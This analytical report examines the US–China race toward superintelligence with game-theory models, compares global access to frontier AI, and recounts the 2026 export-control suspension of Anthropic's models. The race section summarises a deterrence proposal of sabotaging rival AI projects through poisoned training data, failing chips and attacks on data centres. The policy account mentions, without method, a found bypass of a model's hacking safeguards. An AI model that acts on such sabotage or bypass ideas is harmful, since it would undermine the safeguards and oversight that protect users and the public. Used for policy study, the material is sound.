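These protections might not survive superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner feared a robotic army that would never join a revolt, but such an army would be just as loyal to an American president who refused to leave office. Supporters of racing only have to show that Chinese dominance would be worse than American dominance, not that American dominance would be safe. Many people would accept that it would be worse, but the important question is by how much.

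### How a race story can make itself true

In a security dilemma, two countries can end up racing even if neither wants to dominate the other, because each can see the other's actions but not its intentions. When one country acts to protect itself and the other responds, the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry.

Anthropic's policy proposals of 14 May 2026 are an example of this. The company argued that the United States should use tighter controls on chips and distillation to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, at least twice the lead it probably had. It estimated that this would give the country about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic presented the plan as protection against an authoritarian government.

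In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, argues that Chinese fears of the plan are rational. He compares the situation to the years between August 1945 and August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks China might act first by taking control of trade through the Taiwan Strait, since factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the most advanced chips. China could do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving the United States to decide whether to resist.

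This is speculation about what Chinese leaders might do. The historical comparison is partly reassuring, since the Soviet Union did not start a war to end the American nuclear monopoly, and the United States did not use the bomb against it. In September, three months after Ferguson's paper, Beijing and Washington held talks on AI.

But governments have considered preventive attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They add that AI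 is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side has to guess how far ahead the other is.

The claim that the two countries are racing can therefore become true even if it starts out false. If American leaders keep saying that whoever is first will rule, Chinese leaders who mainly wanted AI for factories have a new reason to want superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that by racing, a country may convince its rival that mutual restraint is impossible. In 2025 they saw signs that no AGI race had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight.

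Some of the signs have changed since then. In 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for a dedicated government supply of compute, and Beijing proposed export controls on some Chinese AI tools. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model as a precaution, and Beijing's concern about the model also fits the pattern of a security dilemma.

Supporters of racing can answer that a security dilemma requires two countries that mainly want to be safe. If Beijing intended to dominate others whatever Washington did, American restraint would achieve little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think nobody can be certain of that. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 chip also suggests that it is not determined to win no matter what.

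### Could an agreement hold?

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail. Its supporters want developers to stop when tests find dangerous abilities such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. Without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, so both would continue.

Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, so both break it and end up worse off than if they had kept it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with this game and change the payoffs as they go. Each number in the table is an outcome's value to one country.

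| Assumption | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race argument's own view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is also very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation also reduces the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last row describes a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each country does best by holding back as long as the other does too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

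Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but even going by order alone, much depends on the last step. In the third row, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if its rival races. A country has a reason to hold back only in the fourth row, which assumes that the two countries can cooperate and that doing so makes everyone safer. If the numbers were exact, a country in that row should hold back when it thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that its rival would too.

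Nuclear history gives some idea of when such trust is possible. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. One study that Hatz reviewed concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It also argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If that applies to AI, Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then offer China a deal would look as unfair to Beijing as the Baruch Plan did to Moscow. But another study in Hatz's review finds that a technology race is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, so countries may be most willing to make an agreement when the race between them is most dangerous.

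Rivals can also help each other without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country would benefit if a rival lost control of superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues think every country has an incentive to share methods for making AI do what people intend.

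Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats instead of promises. Hendrycks's co-authors, Schmidt and Wang, had helped persuade Washington that it was in an AI race with China, yet their paper opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It argues that satellites would easily spot the site, many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would act before the United States could dominate it.

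*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, then secretly tamper with the training data or make chips fail. If that did not work, they could openly attack data centres or power plants with cyberweapons, and as a last resort with missiles. The paper argues that the great powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, it recommends that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

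Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time but could not last. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need fewer large data centres, so there will be less to attack. Better security could also make sabotage impossible, leaving missiles as the only threat. One country might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training superintelligence there.

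Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other is building, and this is hard to find out for the same reasons that treaties are hard to verify. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a facility and report only whether it was following the rules, so that neither country had to reveal its methods. But if such inspectors worked, they could check a treaty too, so the fourth claim is too strong, although nobody has yet shown that this kind of inspection works.

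### What competition does to safety

Supporters of racing have two reasons to think it adds little danger. Safety researchers learn most from the newest models and can use them as assistants, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too. A country with a large lead could also pause near the end of the race to check that its systems were under control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of models. Legislation and diplomacy are even harder to speed up. Solving the technical problem of control would also not stop a ruler's misuse of AI, a preventive war, or a gradual, unintended transfer of power to machines.

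*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

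A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same level of safety and one of them lowers it by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Each extra chance of winning is worth *s × e*, because that is the difference to the team between its own success and a rival's. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs it *ε/n*. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

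*s × e / μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*n × e*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of skill (*μ*) | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the first row, each team has a 50 percent chance of winning with an AI that works half the time, so the race is worth 0.25 to each team. If both chose total safety, it would be worth 0.5. Even two teams that see each other's success as a disaster would gain from an agreement that both had to keep.

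The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that teams give up speed in direct proportion to their precautions and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The model is more useful for showing what makes a race dangerous. Having more teams increases the danger, and the American side alone includes several competing companies. Greater enmity (*e*) also increases it, and a technology leader who tells the public that a Chinese victory would end freedom is encouraging people to put *e* close to 1.

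Another version of the model supports the idea that a large lead allows more caution. In this version, every team knows every other team's capability, and the most capable team wins. The second team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than the capability gap, *Δ*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ/e*, where *e* is enmity, the second team gains nothing by overtaking it, so the leader has no reason to cut corners further. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3. Either doubling the gap or halving the enmity would raise it to 0.6.

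Overall, knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent. When the teams are close, the leader knows it has little room for precautions. Published estimates of how many months separate Chinese and American models could have a similar effect.

Other kinds of information can make a race safer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that increase the risk of a shared disaster as they advance a technology. Either firm can stop for good at any time and keep earning money from what it has already built. When the risk is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If it takes them too long to find out, both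 may continue until the disaster happens.

Whether rivals keep racing also depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, two firms that would both prefer to stop still race until disaster. They are very unlikely to do so when trust is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

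The two models suggest that governments should favor inspections that confirm a rival has stopped over inspections that reveal how capable it is. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that when trust is moderate, a modest improvement in monitoring can backfire, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

### When racing pays

A government that accepted all these dangers might still race if it thought losing was bad enough. Suppose it values winning at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's victory at *L*. If it does not race, it has a 5 percent chance of disaster and, if there is no disaster, a 50 percent chance of winning. Racing raises the chance of disaster to 15 percent and the chance of winning to 80 percent. The two choices are then worth:

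- Holding back: 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5*L*)
- Racing: 0.85 × (0.8 + 0.2*L*)

| Value of a rival's victory (*L*) | Holding back | Racing | Highest risk of disaster at which racing still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.475 | 0.68 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.7125 | 0.765 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 0.855 | 0.816 | 11% |

With these odds, racing is the better choice only if *L* is below about 0.67. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about racing because one finds a Chinese victory much harder to accept. The first row corresponds to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Hendrycks and colleagues use to explain why officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

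The value of *L* depends on what counts as a disaster. If it means human extinction, racing is worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be more than a third as bad as extinction, with both measured against an American victory. Few people would consider even a very bad government that harmful. If the disaster is recoverable, such as an economic collapse, *L* would be lower and racing would look better.

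The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't respond. If both countries race, each again has a 50 percent chance of winning, but the risk of disaster stays at 15 percent or more. Both are then worse off than if neither had raced, whatever the value of *L*. When *L* is 0.5, for example, each can expect at most 0.6375 instead of 0.7125.

If *L* is 0.5, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather race no matter what the other does. If *L* is 0.8, they are in a trust dilemma, and each would rather hold back as long as the other does. People who disagree about which game the United States and China are playing are therefore partly disagreeing about how bad it would be to lose.

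Once a country is sure that its rival is racing, the size of the danger may no longer affect whether it races too. If the risk of disaster is the same whether one country races or both do, the second country cannot reduce that risk by holding back, and only gives up its chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which players who fear coming second will race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. A government that convinces its rival that it is racing may therefore remove the rival's main reason to be careful.

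## Who can use the most advanced AI today?

In most countries, anyone with an internet connection can use a capable AI assistant for free. Far fewer people can use the strongest models. They have to pay, live somewhere the developer does business and, for some abilities, get the developer's approval. The developers' own staff can use new models before anyone else.

### How many people use AI

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, said its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Many people use both, so adding the figures would count them twice.

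Microsoft tries to count people instead of accounts. It uses anonymised records of activity on its own software to estimate how many people aged 15 to 64 used any generative AI tool in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026, an estimated 18.8 percent of that age group worldwide did so, according to EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). That is about a billion people, fewer than OpenAI alone reports. Children, people over 64 and people with several accounts may explain some of the difference. Microsoft has limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes, so the true number of users is probably higher.

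Americans build many of the best models but are not the heaviest users. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 percent in Singapore used AI, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). The United States ranked 21st with 33 percent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese account of the same data.

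The poorest countries are much further behind. By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income ones, according to World Bank figures in Rediff's *World Bank* (2026). The rate in high-income countries was about 35 times the rate in low-income ones. These figures understate the gap because many people in low-income countries have no internet connection and are not counted.

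Anthropic found a similar pattern in 2025 for its assistant Claude. A country with 1 percent higher income per person had about 0.7 percent more Claude use per working-age person. If that relationship holds at all income levels, people in a country ten times as rich use Claude about five times as much. Income is only part of the reason, since rich countries also have better internet connections and more office work.

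### Countries without service

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each exclude China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria from the services in the table below. About 1.7 billion people, a fifth of the world's population, live in those countries. The companies publish lists of the places they serve, and OpenAI says it keeps no public list of the others, so exclusions have to be inferred from the countries missing from those lists. The table draws on OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's equivalent page, which covers its developer tools but not the consumer Gemini app.

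| Service | Date of list | Other countries without service |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | June 2026 | Venezuela |
| Google AI Studio and Gemini API | June 2026 | Afghanistan, Myanmar |
| Claude | April 2026 | Afghanistan, Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Venezuela, Yemen |

The extra countries on Anthropic's row have roughly half a billion people in total. American sanctions and export rules help explain some of the exclusions, but not all. OpenAI and Google both serve Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so Anthropic's absence from those countries looks like its own decision.

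OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that the company will block anyone who uses a payment method from an unsupported country. People get around such barriers, as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found in February showed. People in China also have good domestic assistants, so exclusion leaves them using models some months behind the best. Cuba and Syria have no comparable developers, so people there depend on what foreign companies let them use.

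Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as by country. In September 2025 it barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Chinese firms had kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate, and that the firms could use Claude to help China's army or distil it to train competing models.

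The rule is based on ownership, so two neighbouring offices in Singapore can have different rights to the same model. It treats a Chinese-owned game studio the same as a military supplier. Anthropic would say that it cannot reliably tell them apart and that a subsidiary can pass on what it learns. That is a reasonable national security argument, but under the rule a customer can lose access without doing anything wrong.

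### What paying users get

Claude's free users do not get Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, individuals need a paid plan, and developers can pay per token.

Free users lose little by not having Fable 5.2 if they want help with a letter, but a great deal if they want to hand over a whole project. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most everyday tasks, scored 21.3 percent. On a test of office work, the models scored nearly the same, and Opus was slightly ahead on one of the two measures.

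Anthropic charges developers $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. Suppose an AI agent takes in 2 million tokens, roughly 1.5 million words, on a long programming job because it rereads its files and notes at each step. If it also writes 200,000 tokens, the input costs $16 and the output $8, for a total of $24.

A typical full-time American worker earns $24 in less than an hour. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day (raised from $2.15 in June 2025). For someone at that line, $24 is eight days' income. In practice it is more, because the World Bank adjusts the line for local prices and Anthropic does not adjust its prices that way. In many poor countries, $3.00 on the World Bank's scale is worth about a dollar at market exchange rates, so the same job would cost more than three weeks' income.

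The actual bill can be lower, because material the model has already processed costs only $0.20 per million tokens to read again. If nine-tenths of the input were reread material, the job would cost about $10. The bill can also be higher, since customers can pay double for answers up to 2.5 times as fast.

However, poor users don't always need the strongest model. In Ghana, the Rori tutoring system sends mathematics lessons by text message to basic phones. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) credits it with nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 per student, about a fifth of the cost of that single programming job. The report advises most developing countries to adapt existing tools to local languages and conditions before considering building their own frontier models.

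### Approved users and company staff

Paying customers cannot use everything Fable 5.2 can do. When a customer's question sets off Anthropic's safeguards on hacking or biology, an older and less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Security teams and life scientists whose legitimate work is hampered by these safeguards can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic has published the new generation's results in hacking and protein design only for Mythos.

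In April, Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Mythos under a programme called Project Glasswing, and it later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Most of the world's governments, hospitals and banks are still outside the programme, and some of them run the same vulnerable software as those inside.

Ordinary customers have gained some access too. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said its safeguards would interfere with 85 percent fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Some users would also see about 60 percent fewer interruptions on cybersecurity. One company founder had told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions.

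AI developers' own employees get access first. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before selected organisations did, and about fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5 in June. A head start that long matters more when models improve quickly, and outsiders usually learn about it only afterwards.

### Weights and computing power

Anyone can download the weights of the best Chinese models, but few people own the hardware to run the largest of them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Of all AI compute, 72 percent is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries, where more than three-quarters of people live. The figure for China is probably somewhat too low, since the ownership estimates in Epoch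 AI's *AI Chip Owners* leave out smuggled chips.

The companies that train the best models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, a competitor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading American developer was using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

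| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and half for research. By the end of the year each half came to around 870,000 H100 equivalents. Spread over roughly a billion users, the customers' half is about one chip for every 1,150 people. If OpenAI had 5,000 researchers, the other half would give each of them about 170 chips. The 5,000 is an assumption, but the difference would be very large with any plausible figure.

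The world's chips could serve advanced AI to many more people than they do. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta, for example, use a good deal of theirs to choose which ads and posts to show people.

### A say in the rules

Users have the least say in the rules. Anthropic changed its terms to exclude Chinese-owned companies without needing anyone else's agreement, and OpenAI can suspend an account for use in a country it does not support. Paying customers have some influence because they can leave, and Anthropic loosened its safeguards after many of them complained. People in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, such as Mali, lack that influence because they are not customers.

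The World Bank finds that developing countries are systematically underrepresented in international AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations. Meanwhile, the number of firms lobbying on AI in the United States has risen quickly since 2018.

### Which gaps are widening

Microsoft publishes separate figures for the Global North, meaning wealthy industrialised countries, and the Global South, which covers most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. The table uses figures for both regions from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), and from press accounts of 2026 Q2.

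| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft wrote that AI adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South during 2025, by 1.8 percentage points against 1.0. Relative to where they started, both regions grew by about 8 percent. The gap in the share of people using AI is therefore widening, even though the two regions are growing at about the same rate. The South would have to grow much faster than the North to catch up before the North runs out of new users. The Korea Times reports that Microsoft blames the gap on shortages of electricity, internet connections and digital skills, which cheaper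 models would not fix.

The gap looks smaller among businesses. One in five small firms that the World Bank surveyed in six developing economies uses AI chatbots, modestly below the American share. In Nigeria, formal businesses use AI about as much as American ones do, according to Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026), but many Nigerians work outside formal businesses. The World Bank also says that firms in developing countries mostly use AI for searching, writing and translating, and have seldom changed how they operate.

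Prices for the best models are falling. The $24 programming job would have cost $30 on Fable 5.1 in September, and Fable 5.2 is a much better model. But ownership of compute is becoming more concentrated. The five largest owners had 63 percent of it in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Better models also give rich users more to buy. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand subordinate agents on one project. If each of a thousand agents did $24 worth of work, the project would cost $24,000. A large company could pay that every day, but most people in the world earn less than that in a year.

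## What happened when the US government decided who could use a model?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two strongest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 approved organisations use one of them again, and the public regained access to the other on 1 July. In the same weeks the White House had OpenAI limit its new model to about 20 customers. The government had never used export law this way, and no court has ruled on whether it could.

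### The voluntary plan of 2 June

Ten days before the order, President Trump had chosen a much lighter approach. Officials had been considering since at least the spring whether to check the strongest models before release, and an early draft would have made the checks mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump postponed a later draft in May. The version he signed on 2 June was voluntary and cut the review period from 90 days to 30, Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported.

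Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out how a review should work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Under a further clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model.

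Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Organisations like these rarely have staff who could negotiate early access with an AI company.

The joint choice of partners drew immediate criticism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. Earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its technology.

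### Off the market after three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It took effect immediately and did not cover the company's older models.

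The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that officials were worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could exploit such powerful models. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Dario Amodei had resisted.

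Anthropic replied the same evening that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that the weakness was narrow, that other public models could do the same things, and that no tester had found a general way past Fable 5's safeguards. It wrote that withdrawing every model with a weakness of this kind would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

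Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, although Amazon and the government had reviewed the evidence with it. If the conclusion is right, foreigners barred from Fable 5 could still get from a Chinese company whatever this weakness made available.

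The government still had a case for acting fast. On 12 June officials could not be sure how serious the weakness was, and an attacker could have exploited it while they investigated. Blocking only users in China and Russia would have done little, because a foreign intelligence service can easily open an account in another country. But a faulty safeguard is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy. Export law gave officials power over foreigners' access, so they used that power on a problem that had little to do with nationality.

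### Who got the models back first

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the approved list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Many were already members of Project Glasswing.

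For a few days after Lutnick's letter, more than 100 organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, but no customer could use Fable 5, the version Anthropic had made safer for the public. This makes sense if officials trusted the approved users more than they trusted any safeguard.

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objected that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies or why it had excluded everyone else. The department had not published its criteria.

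The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new safety filter. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which makes the 19-day shutdown harder to justify. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

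Anthropic also made promises that went further than the executive order. It would give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the government's testers, tell the government quickly about serious weaknesses, and set aside computing power for government research. These may be sensible precautions, but they were also concessions from a company that was preparing to go public and whose best product the government had just shut down.

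### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day of Lutnick's second letter. Quartz (2026) reported that only about 20 partners would get access at first, because two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked for the limit. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". An unnamed source told Axios that officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

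Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI had shown the government its plans before launch and agreed to a request, whereas Anthropic had received a binding order after its launch. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after everyone had seen what could happen to a company that refused. It also openly criticized the process, writing that it should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

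The request to OpenAI weakens but doesn't remove the suspicion that officials were simply punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Anthropic had also worked with the government in the weeks before its launch, when officials and outside testers spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses in Fable 5, but it got an order instead of a request.

| Dates (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
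|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A few Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US organisations | About 20 approved partners |
| 1 to 8 July | General public | Approved organisations | Approved partners |
| From 9 July | General public | Approved organisations | General public |

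Staged releases like these delay the public's access to new models but not the developers' own access. Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, expected the gap between what companies have internally and what everyone else can use to widen steadily. thezvi thought instead that the public would stay a fixed amount of time behind. Both could be right, because a fixed delay creates a larger capability gap when models improve faster. At the pace of about 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured in early 2026, a two-month delay leaves the public a little over two points behind. If the pace doubled, the same delay would leave the public almost five points behind.

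A delay also shrinks the lead that Americans can use. If the best Chinese models are six months behind and the US government holds back each American release for two months, the lead in publicly available models falls to four months, although it remains six months inside the laboratories.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing a rule that applies to every seller. Some sections of its regulations also let it inform a single company by letter that particular exports need a licence. These "is informed" letters can take effect at once, without public comment, and officials had already used them to restrict sales of AI chips.

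The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two legal grounds in the June letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

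Mayer Brown doubted several parts of the department's reasoning:

- Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology, apparently for the first time. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 had covered a model's weights, which someone can copy and take abroad. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one.
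- The department treated use over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. All three are still on its website.
- The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries. Commerce had never before used it to require licences for every foreign person in the world.

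The second doubt matters most to anyone who relies on hosted access. American law has long treated showing a controlled design to a Chinese colleague in California as a "deemed export" to China. This is how an order about exports could reach foreigners living in the United States. But the colleague learns the design, whereas a person who asks Claude a question does not learn how to build Claude.

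Congress also seemed to think the department lacked this power, since the House's January bill to extend export controls to remote use would hardly have been necessary otherwise.

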